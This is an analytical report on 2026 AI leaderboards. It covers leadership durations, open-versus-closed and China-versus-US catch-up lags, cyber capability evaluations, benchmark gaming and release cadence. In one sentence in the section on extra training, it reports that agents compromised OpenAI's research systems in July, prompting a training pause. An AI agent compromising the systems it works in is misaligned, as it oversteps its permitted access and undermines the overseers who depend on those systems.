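Since June 2026, the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index have differed from those on the ECI. Before the index was revised in September, GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth with 61.2 points, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1), according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The revision left Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 0.3 points before the revision to six in the scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on September 9. Artificial Analysis now lists the same model at 57, its third score in about three months.

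Whether Astra ever led on this index therefore depends on the version. It never came close to first place on the first version. It shared first place on the second version from the day it came out, and it trails Opus 5.5 by two points on the current one.

Piecing together the versions gives the following stays for models on general sale:

- Fable 5 led for 45 days, from June 9 to July 24.
- Opus 5 led for 39 days, until September 1.
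- Fable 5.1 led or shared the lead for 21 days, until September 22.
- Opus 5.5 led for 48 days, until November 9.
- Fable 5.2 has led since then.

Opus 5 is on this list but never led the ECI, where it scored 0.9 points below Fable 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a restricted release, scored one point above Opus 5.5 in late October, so including restricted models would cut Opus 5.5's time in first place to about five weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place when it arrived, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

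On both indexes, most completed stays in first place lasted between three weeks and three months. Which lab leads in late 2026, however, depends on the measure. Among models on general sale, Anthropic has led or shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis index for all 179 days since June 9. On the ECI, Astra had interrupted Anthropic's lead by September 3. On GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2.

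### Turning points into months

A lead in points means little to most readers, so it is tempting to convert it into time. Epoch AI found that the top of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Earlier models without this feature, together with later ones of the same kind up to GPT-4.5, improved by six points a year. At 14 points a year,

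months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

One point then corresponds to about 26 days. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the previous record comes to 4.3 months, and Fable 5's 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro comes to 20 days.

These figures show how long the frontier usually takes to move that far, but they are poor predictions of how long a lead will last. OpenAI's o1-mini led by 6.64 points, which converts to 173 days, but OpenAI itself replaced the model after 96. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 2.77 points converts to 72 days but lasted 23. GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.29 points converts to eight days, but the model stayed first for 42. A model stays first until someone releases a better one, and the size of its lead only loosely affects when that happens.

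The conversion is also inaccurate for models further behind. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models, which corresponded to an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, that gap would be almost seven months.

The rate may be changing. Epoch fitted the trend of 14 points a year to models up to Fable 5, which scored 162.48 in June. Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a pace of about 27 points a year. Part of that rise comes from refitting, since Fable 5.1's score went up by two points without any change to the model, and any pace calculated up to a record jump will look fast. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but caution that it is one data point. If the faster pace were real and continued, a five-point lead would equal a little over two months of progress instead of four.

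The sum also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It argues that the ECI's nearly straight line and the exponential curve of another popular measure, the length of task a model can complete, show the same trend with the vertical axis transformed, and that neither really measures capability. If so, rankings and dates are more reliable than differences in points, and it is safer to express a gap in months by looking up when the leading lab first reached the follower's score.

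## Measuring how long rivals take to catch up

A table of scores and release dates can be used to measure a catch-up lag in two ways. The first counts back from the follower's release to the date the leader first reached the same score. By this measure, the best open-weight model of July 2026 was about four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index when it came out. The second counts forward from the leader's release to the date a follower matched its score. On the same index, open-weight models took about eight months to match GPT-5.

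### Forward and backward lag

A forward lag is the time from the leader's release of a model until a follower matches it. A backward lag is measured from the release of a follower's new model back to the day the leader first scored at least as high.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on July 16, 2026, scores 157.33 in Epoch AI's data of September 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fell short of that score in February with 156.22, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on March 5 with 158.55. Kimi K3 launched 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, so its backward lag was 4.4 months.

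GPT-5, which came out on August 7, 2025, scores 150.00. The first open-weight model to match it was Z.AI's GLM-5.1, with 150.85 on April 7, 2026, so the forward lag was 243 days, or 8.0 months.

The two results differ even when both come from the same model. The table covers the five models that raised the open-weight record in 2026, up to September 1. The last column gives the longest forward lag each model ended, if any.

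| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Leader first at that level | Backward lag | Longest forward lag ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 27 | 148.22 | GPT-5, Aug 7, 2025 | 5.7 months | 9.4 months (o3) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 7 | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 18, 2025 | 4.6 months | 8.0 months (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 20 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 18, 2025 | 5.0 months | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 16 | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 18, 2025 | 6.9 months | – |
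| Kimi K3 | Jul 16 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 5, 2026 | 4.4 months | 7.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

GLM-5.1 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, eight months after GPT-5. But it also beat GPT-5 Pro, which had scored 150.29 in October. The first closed model to score higher than GLM-5.1 was Gemini 3 Pro in November, so counting back from GLM-5.1 gives a lag of only 4.6 months.

A backward lag can be shorter than the forward lag ending on the same date, but never longer. Labs improve in jumps, so a follower usually surpasses the model it is catching up to. The backward lag can then start from a later and better model, which makes it shorter. The two lags would be equal if labs improved a little every day.

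The jumps also make the backward lag rise and fall. On July 15 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, whose level Gemini 3 Pro had passed 7.9 months earlier. Kimi K3's release immediately cut the lag to 4.4 months. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 5.9 months on September 1. Journalists tend to measure it in the week of a follower's launch, when it is near its lowest point.

The backward lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that a follower offers now. It measures how far behind the frontier a buyer will be with an open-weight model. The forward lag is how long the leader has a capability before a follower matches it. This matters more to a lab that has to earn back the cost of a model, and to a government that wants to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads.

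Nobody can observe the forward lag of the newest models. In the September data, for example, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was by then 180 days old. An average of completed forward lags leaves out cases like this, so it tends to be too short. The alternative is to forecast the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fitted trend lines to ECI scores and estimated that Chinese labs would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

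### How sensitive the numbers are

The measured lag depends on what counts as a match. In November 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, 0.03 points short of GPT-5's level. If a model must fully reach that level, Anthropic didn't match GPT-5 until Opus 4.6 the following February, a lag of 6.0 months. If Opus 4.5 counts, the lag was 3.6 months. No benchmark is precise enough to distinguish two models 0.03 points apart, so 3.6 months is clearly the better figure.

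Rescoring causes the same trouble. In an older version of the data, Epoch AI scored GLM-5.1 at 149.94, just under GPT-5. Using that version makes Kimi K2.6 the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 and gives a longer forward lag of 8.4 months.

The lag also depends on which of the leader's models is used for comparison, since the follower's score nearly always falls between two of them. Using the model just above gives a shorter lag than using the one just below. scaling01 reports both, and for Kimi K3 they were 4.4 and 5.3 months. A third method fits a line through each side's best models and measures the time between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. The fitted lines are less sensitive to when individual models happened to be released, but they can't show a sudden break in the trend, and Kimi K3 may have been one.

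Finally, the lag depends on whether the frontier includes OpenAI's expensive "Pro" models. Without them, the first model to score above Kimi K3 is GPT-5.5, from April 23, and the backward lag falls from 4.4 months to 2.8. A sensible range for Kimi K3's lag is therefore three to six months, and most published estimates based on the ECI have about that much uncertainty, whether or not it is reported.

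### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026 it repeated the comparison for models since January and found a gap of four months and eight points. The increase is too small to mean much, because the 90% interval for the newer gap is 7 to 11 points, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, and so includes the earlier figure.

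All five backward lags in the table above are longer than four months, so Epoch's own calculation probably uses a looser definition of a match. It also covers only released models. All of these figures understate the lead of labs that keep stronger models to themselves.

The comparison between countries gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The gap between countries is different from the gap between open and closed models, although people often use the two interchangeably. Meta's Llama models were American but open, and some of Alibaba's best Qwen models are Chinese but closed. The seven-month average also includes the slow early years, and the newest models in that dataset date from December 2025.

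The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models on its own servers. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI scores models much as Epoch does, but gives each task only a difficulty and no slope. It weights five fields equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and converts the result to a scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

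CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so its result is worth checking against another source. Epoch's index gives a similar lag for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.24 there, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, eight and a half months earlier. CAISI's eight months is so much longer than Epoch's four mostly because of the choice of model. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and that model was five months behind.

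CAISI's newest overall evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this stronger model, released in June, was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, and on the ECI the lag is just under seven months.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, and contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The coding result was real, but a model can lead in one kind of programming and still trail in general ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, because it scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On the broader ECI, it was three or four times as far behind.

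A small gap in performance can still mean a lag of many months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's ECI score was also about 3% below Fable 5's, yet the model was more than four months behind the frontier. Percentage differences in ECI scores are meaningless anyway, because the scale has no natural zero.

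### Cybersecurity

A follower can be close in one field and far behind in another, and governments have focused most on hacking. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in October on a version of the ECI built only from cybersecurity tests, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart place it between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), about six to seven months behind those models.

That count runs to October, but GLM-5.3 came out earlier, and analysts were already writing about it on August 21. Mythos Preview had passed GLM-5.3's level on April 7, with a score of 165, so the backward lag at release was at most four and a half months. The shorter figure measures how quickly Z.AI caught up, and the longer one measures how old the best freely available hacking ability was by autumn.

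In July, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months. Its earlier internal evaluations had found six to ten. The newer range comes from two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 from February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps, it performed only like Opus 4.5 from the previous November. CAISI found the same model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The site 4o4 AI reports a study in which the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, measured by how long the tasks take human experts.

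Kimi K3's results also show the difference between short and long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks that ask a model to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the leading models did so on about 20. The assessment is preliminary and doesn't convert these gaps into months.

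Some of the lag in cybersecurity probably reflects an unusual jump by one leader. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when Anthropic announced it. A follower improving at its usual pace would then have had much further to go to catch up.

The main published measurements are below.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 3 |
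| Data to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | China and the United States since 2023, ECI | 7 (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January, ECI | 4 |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | 6 |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
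| Jul 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Oct 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

### Are the lags shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, concluding that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Because old benchmarks become too easy for newer models, they chose a separate set for each era. They used school mathematics and short programming problems for the early scaling era, competition mathematics and expert questions for the reasoning era, and tests of coding, web research and computer use for the agentic era. Within each era, they scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weight.

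They then timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era it took 4.8 months, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. The early era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed in July 2024. That took about 17 months if counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling the model to developers.

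These are forward lags, so it is possible to time the same starting models on the ECI.

| Closed model | Months to match, SemiAnalysis | Months to match, ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 | 4.6 to 13.6 |
| o1-preview | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 7.1 |

The halving disappears on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the original DeepSeek R1 had already beaten o1-preview in January 2025. The range of catch-up times for GPT-3.5 Turbo is wide because OpenAI updated the model. Llama 2 70B scored slightly above the June 2023 version in July 2023, but no open model beat the November 2023 version until April 2024.

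The trend also depends on which model starts each era. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the study's own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so starting with it would make the lag fall from 8.5 months to six, rather than by half. The ECI results also depend on this choice. Starting the reasoning era with the full o1 instead of o1-preview raises that era's lag from 4.3 months to 7.2. With three eras and one starting model in each, the choice of models could produce almost any trend.

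A better test measures how long open-weight models took to match each record-setting model. In the September ECI data, they took 16 months to match GPT-4. The median lag was 4.5 months for the six record-setting models of 2024 and 7.6 months for the seven of 2025. Open-weight models matched GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, in 5.3 months. They have clearly caught up faster than they did with GPT-4, but the lag has gone up and down since then.

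Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found both patterns in one dataset. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, took the best open-model score on the Artificial Analysis index each month and looked up when closed models had first reached it. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero in early December 2026, the date in the title. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks, the average lag was almost perfectly flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

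The two results are compatible because the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. A composite weighted towards coding, as the Artificial Analysis index is, will therefore show open models catching up. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of the index's weight in July.

The flat average treats all 18 benchmarks as equally important, which they are not to most buyers, and Dborin wrote in about June, before Kimi K3. It is still the more informative result about general ability, and other broad measures agree with it. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* describes CAISI's chart of the two countries up to May as two lines with similar slopes, six to nine months apart. UK AISI's estimates instead suggest a shrinking lag in cyber, but the old and new ranges overlap.

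The claim that lags are shrinking is therefore right for coding, plausible for cybersecurity and unsupported for general ability since 2024.

### Public tests and private ones

Coding scores are also the easiest to inflate. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train a model on them, which will raise its score more than its usefulness.

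Private tests are the best check on estimates of how long rivals take to catch up. In CAISI's private test, PortBench, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and the new version must pass hidden tests. SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, is a public benchmark of real software problems.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
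| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by four points on the public test and by 18 on the private one. Z.AI had described the model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose likewise put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

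This doesn't prove that the Chinese labs trained their models to do well on the public test. Opus 4.6 also does much worse on PortBench, so part of the drop must come from PortBench being harder. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified are bunched near the top, which hides differences between models. Followers may also learn long tasks last, as the results from the cyber ranges suggest. Each of these explanations is a reason to distrust a short lag measured on easy, public tests.

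Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, and scaling01 found that none of the 35 tested cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

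SemiAnalysis had a similar experience with its own tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the composite its analysts built for the agentic era, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real work. Only the second reason is about the model itself, so their preference is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is less capable. It is better evidence that the composite misses something their work depends on, which is a problem for a method that treats a gap as closed when one composite score passes another.

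Epoch AI's trial of office tasks supports the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with these tasks.

### Lags between the leading labs

American labs also trail one another, some by as much as the Chinese labs do. The next table uses the September ECI data to compare the latest record from each of six labs that were behind the frontier in summer 2026.

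| Lab | Model | Released | ECI | Backward lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Jul 16 | 157.33 | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | Aug 2 | 156.42 | 4.9 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 5 | 155.16 | 5.9 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | Aug 12 | 156.15 | 6.2 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 13 | 157.12 | 5.3 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | Aug 13 | 155.18 | 6.2 months |

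The order is unreliable because all six scores lie within about two points of each other. But as a group these labs were four to six months behind. The Chinese ones were no further back than Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, so by then only OpenAI and Anthropic held what people call the American lead.

Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other. From November 2025 to May 2026, each new Opus model was 1.8 to 3.6 months behind the frontier model, which was nearly always OpenAI's. Anthropic then passed OpenAI with Fable 5, and OpenAI took 86 days to respond with GPT-6 Astra. On this evidence, the lag between the top two labs is two to four months, about half the lag of the labs behind them.

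Google moved from one group to the other and back within a year. It briefly held first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on February 19, 2026, scored 154.61, which put it 2.3 months behind. In Epoch's older version of the data, the same model scores 156.63, which would have put it in the lead until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. Google was therefore at or very near the frontier in February.

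Google then released nothing better for almost six months. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash both scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the frontier rose by about six points. On August 12, Google's best public model was at a level OpenAI had passed 244 days earlier, a lag of 8.0 months. Moonshot's lag that day was 5.3 months. Gemini 3.7 Flash reduced Google's lag somewhat when it arrived the next day, but Gemini 3.8 Flash added little in early September, and by October 12 the lag was back above seven months.

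Google DeepMind made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13. Mantell and Stewart give it 166 points, nine more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and the same as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. Google's lag fell in one day from over seven months to six weeks. Selected partners had been using Argon since September 30, and the lag is four weeks if measured to that date.

Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18 and scored 61 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5.2 had been the first model to pass that level, nine days earlier.

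## Finding out why releases come faster and rivals catch up sooner

Labs release models more often than they did in 2024, and open-weight models match a new record sooner than they matched GPT-4. These two changes may have different causes.

For a lab's successive best models, the release interval depends on how much each release gains and how fast the lab improves:

average interval in years = points gained per release / points gained per year

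A lab that improves by 12 points a year on the ECI and releases a model each time it gains four points has a new best model every four months. It can cut the interval to two months by improving twice as fast or by releasing after every two points. Both changes give customers the same release schedule, but only faster improvement puts the lab further ahead of its rivals.

### More training on an existing base model

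To improve an existing base model with reinforcement learning, a lab first collects tasks that a program can grade, such as fixing a software bug that a test can detect. The model attempts each task many times. Because it chooses its tokens partly at random, some attempts succeed and others fail. The program grades each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

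A common version of the method compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. Suppose the model solves a problem in four of 16 attempts, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The lab therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and it can move to harder ones as the model improves. It can also stop after any round, test the model, release it and continue training from the same weights.

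Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, thinks much of the recent progress comes from work like this. In *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* (Fast Company Middle East), he compares the steady flow of new variants to software patches.

If this explains the short cycles, extra training on an unchanged base should gain at least as much as a typical new record. It did in three cases from 2025, according to ECI scores from Epoch AI:

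| Earlier model | Later model, same base | Days between releases | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4 | 91 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | 5.5 |

The typical record since GPT-4 has added about two points, so these gains are large, and the 90% intervals within each pair do not overlap. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the step from V3 to R1 took less than a fifth of the computing power used to pre-train V3. The evidence on computing power is weaker for the other two pairs. Epoch only assumes that Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pre-training, and its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking's extra training ranges from 1% to 100% of the computing power used for Kimi K2.

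R1 probably took longer to build than the 25 days between its release and V3's, because DeepSeek could have started on it before releasing V3. Each of these pairs also includes a lab's one-time change from a model that answers more or less directly to one that reasons at length. Later updates gained less. R1's May 2025 update added 2.3 points after four months, and Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points below the March version.

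Nobody outside the labs knows how many of the leading models of 2026 share a base, but OpenAI has given one clue about how close to release it trains its models. After agents compromised its research systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, so OpenAI was still training models of that class less than seven weeks before release.

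### More computing power

Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so each year's additions are about 2.5 times the previous year's. In 2023, additions grew about sixfold. A lab with more chips can finish a training run of a given size sooner, or do several runs at once.

The size of individual training runs suggests that labs had room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released 29 months later. That is a threefold rise, while the amount of new capacity being added grew about 15-fold over 2023 and 2024 alone. Both estimates are rough, and GPT-5's could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Labs also need many of their chips to serve customers. Even so, OpenAI probably did not put most of its new capacity into a single larger run.

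Major labs' total monthly releases stayed flat from November 2025 to August 2026, long enough for capacity additions to double. This suggests that computing power doesn't set the pace of releases. More computing power doesn't reliably put a model in first place either. Epoch estimates Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher.

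Chips let a lab keep working when one model is held up. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab with several models in training can have another one ready while its largest is held up.

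### AI that does part of the research

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

An agent-workday is worth less than a human workday. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks still needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures.

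Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads. 新智元 reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, and presents this as the reason releases are coming faster. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reports the 26% figure.

Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and the work Claude leads now takes no human time. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research can go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's view in August that AI makes its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

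AI-led research cannot be what first made releases come faster. Anthropic released models about twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, yet Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. AI-written code is a more likely cause for the later part of that period. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean better models.

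The 2026 data are mixed. If AI-led research shortens the cycle, the intervals between Anthropic's releases should have shrunk as Claude's share of the research grew. In the second half of the year, Anthropic released models more often but replaced its best model less often.

OpenAI staff report larger effects on products. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the coding agent Codex, wrote that having Astra before its release let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes the post in *Living One Model Ahead* as a sign that a lab gains from using its own models first. But Sottiaux sells the model, and his claim is about shipping software, so it is little evidence of how fast OpenAI can train the next one.

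### Smaller steps

Labs could also be dividing the same progress into more releases. If so, each release should gain less than before.

The record-setting models don't show this. Seventeen of them raised the top ECI score from 126.19 for GPT-4 to 162.48 for Claude Fable 5, an average of 2.1 points each. The median gain was 1.2 points in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 1.7 in the first half of 2026. After that, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by three points and Fable 5.2 beat Astra by five.

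But a table of records is poorly suited to finding small steps, because it omits releases that didn't set a record. A better test is to follow one lab's best models in order, whether or not they led the field. The next table does this with the September ECI scores, excluding OpenAI's expensive "Pro" models.

| Lab and period | New best models | Days between them | Points per release | Points per year |
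|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Feb 2024 to Feb 2025 | 3 | 120 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| Anthropic, Feb 2025 to Jun 2026 | 8 | 59 | 2.6 | 16.1 |
| OpenAI, Dec 2024 to Aug 2025 | 2 | 117 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI, Aug 2025 to Jul 2026 | 5 | 67 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

Anthropic released new best models twice as often in the second period, but each brought half as large a gain, so its yearly progress hardly changed. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. This evidence suggests that both labs sped up their releases mostly by making a smaller improvement in each one.

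The result depends on where the periods divide and which models are included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained 7.5 points in February 2025. If it is counted in the later period, Anthropic's gain per release falls only from 3.9 points to 3.1, while its yearly progress rises from 12 points to 17. Smaller gains then explain a little over a third of the shorter interval between releases, and faster progress explains the rest. Including the Pro models changes OpenAI's result even more. Its gain per release stays at about 2.4 points, so faster progress explains all of the shorter interval.

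Smaller steps between releases therefore account for between a third and nearly all of Anthropic's speed-up, and possibly some of OpenAI's. Post-training makes these steps practical because a lab can release an intermediate version without training a new base model. The steps may not stay small, since Opus 5.5 gained three points and Fable 5.2 gained five.

### The acceleration of 2024

The frontier as a whole has also sped up. Epoch AI took the top ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the data. In the best fit, the lines meet at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast.

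Progress probably sped up, but how much and when are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. A line with a bend fit better than a single straight line in 90% of them by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would mean that progress had been speeding up all along. On a different measure, from the evaluation organization METR, the length of tasks that models can complete began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

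Reasoning models and reinforcement learning are the obvious explanation, but the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, five months after the estimated bend and three weeks after the end of its 90% interval. The method may explain the mismatch, because the two fitted lines have to meet, and a sudden jump in September would make the second line start climbing earlier. Epoch's later figures, 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for the others, avoid this problem by sorting the models into two groups beforehand, but that also means they can't independently show when the change happened.

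Faster progress can explain at most part of why stays in first place have become shorter. If every lab doubled its pace and nothing else changed, each stay would be half as long. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Dividing that by Epoch's estimates of the speed-up gives 150 to 190 days, but the median stay since then has been 48 days. GPT-4's unusually large lead and the arrival of more labs able to take first place probably explain much of the remaining difference. Since the spring of 2024, both the pace of progress and the typical stay have been roughly steady.

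Open-weight models did not speed up in the same way. When GPT-4 came out, the best open-weight model in Epoch's data was Meta's LLaMA-65B, with 109.71 points. Llama 3.1 405B reached 128.97 in July 2024, a rise of about 14 points a year, though LLaMA-65B's score could be off by several points, which puts the rate anywhere from 10 to 19. From then to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best open-weight score again rose by about 14 points a year, or 12 if the calculation stops at GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

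This would explain why catch-up lags fell and then stopped falling. Open-weight models were improving faster than the leaders in 2023 and early 2024, so they narrowed the gap. Then the leaders sped up to about the same pace. Rivals catch up sooner than they did with GPT-4 mainly because they start closer. GPT-4 started more than 16 points ahead of the best open-weight model, while GPT-5 started only five points ahead.

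### How advances spread

Cloutier and colleagues describe how followers keep up with better-funded leaders. One lab makes an advance and releases a model that uses it. Rivals then work out what the advance was, reproduce it and build it into their own models.

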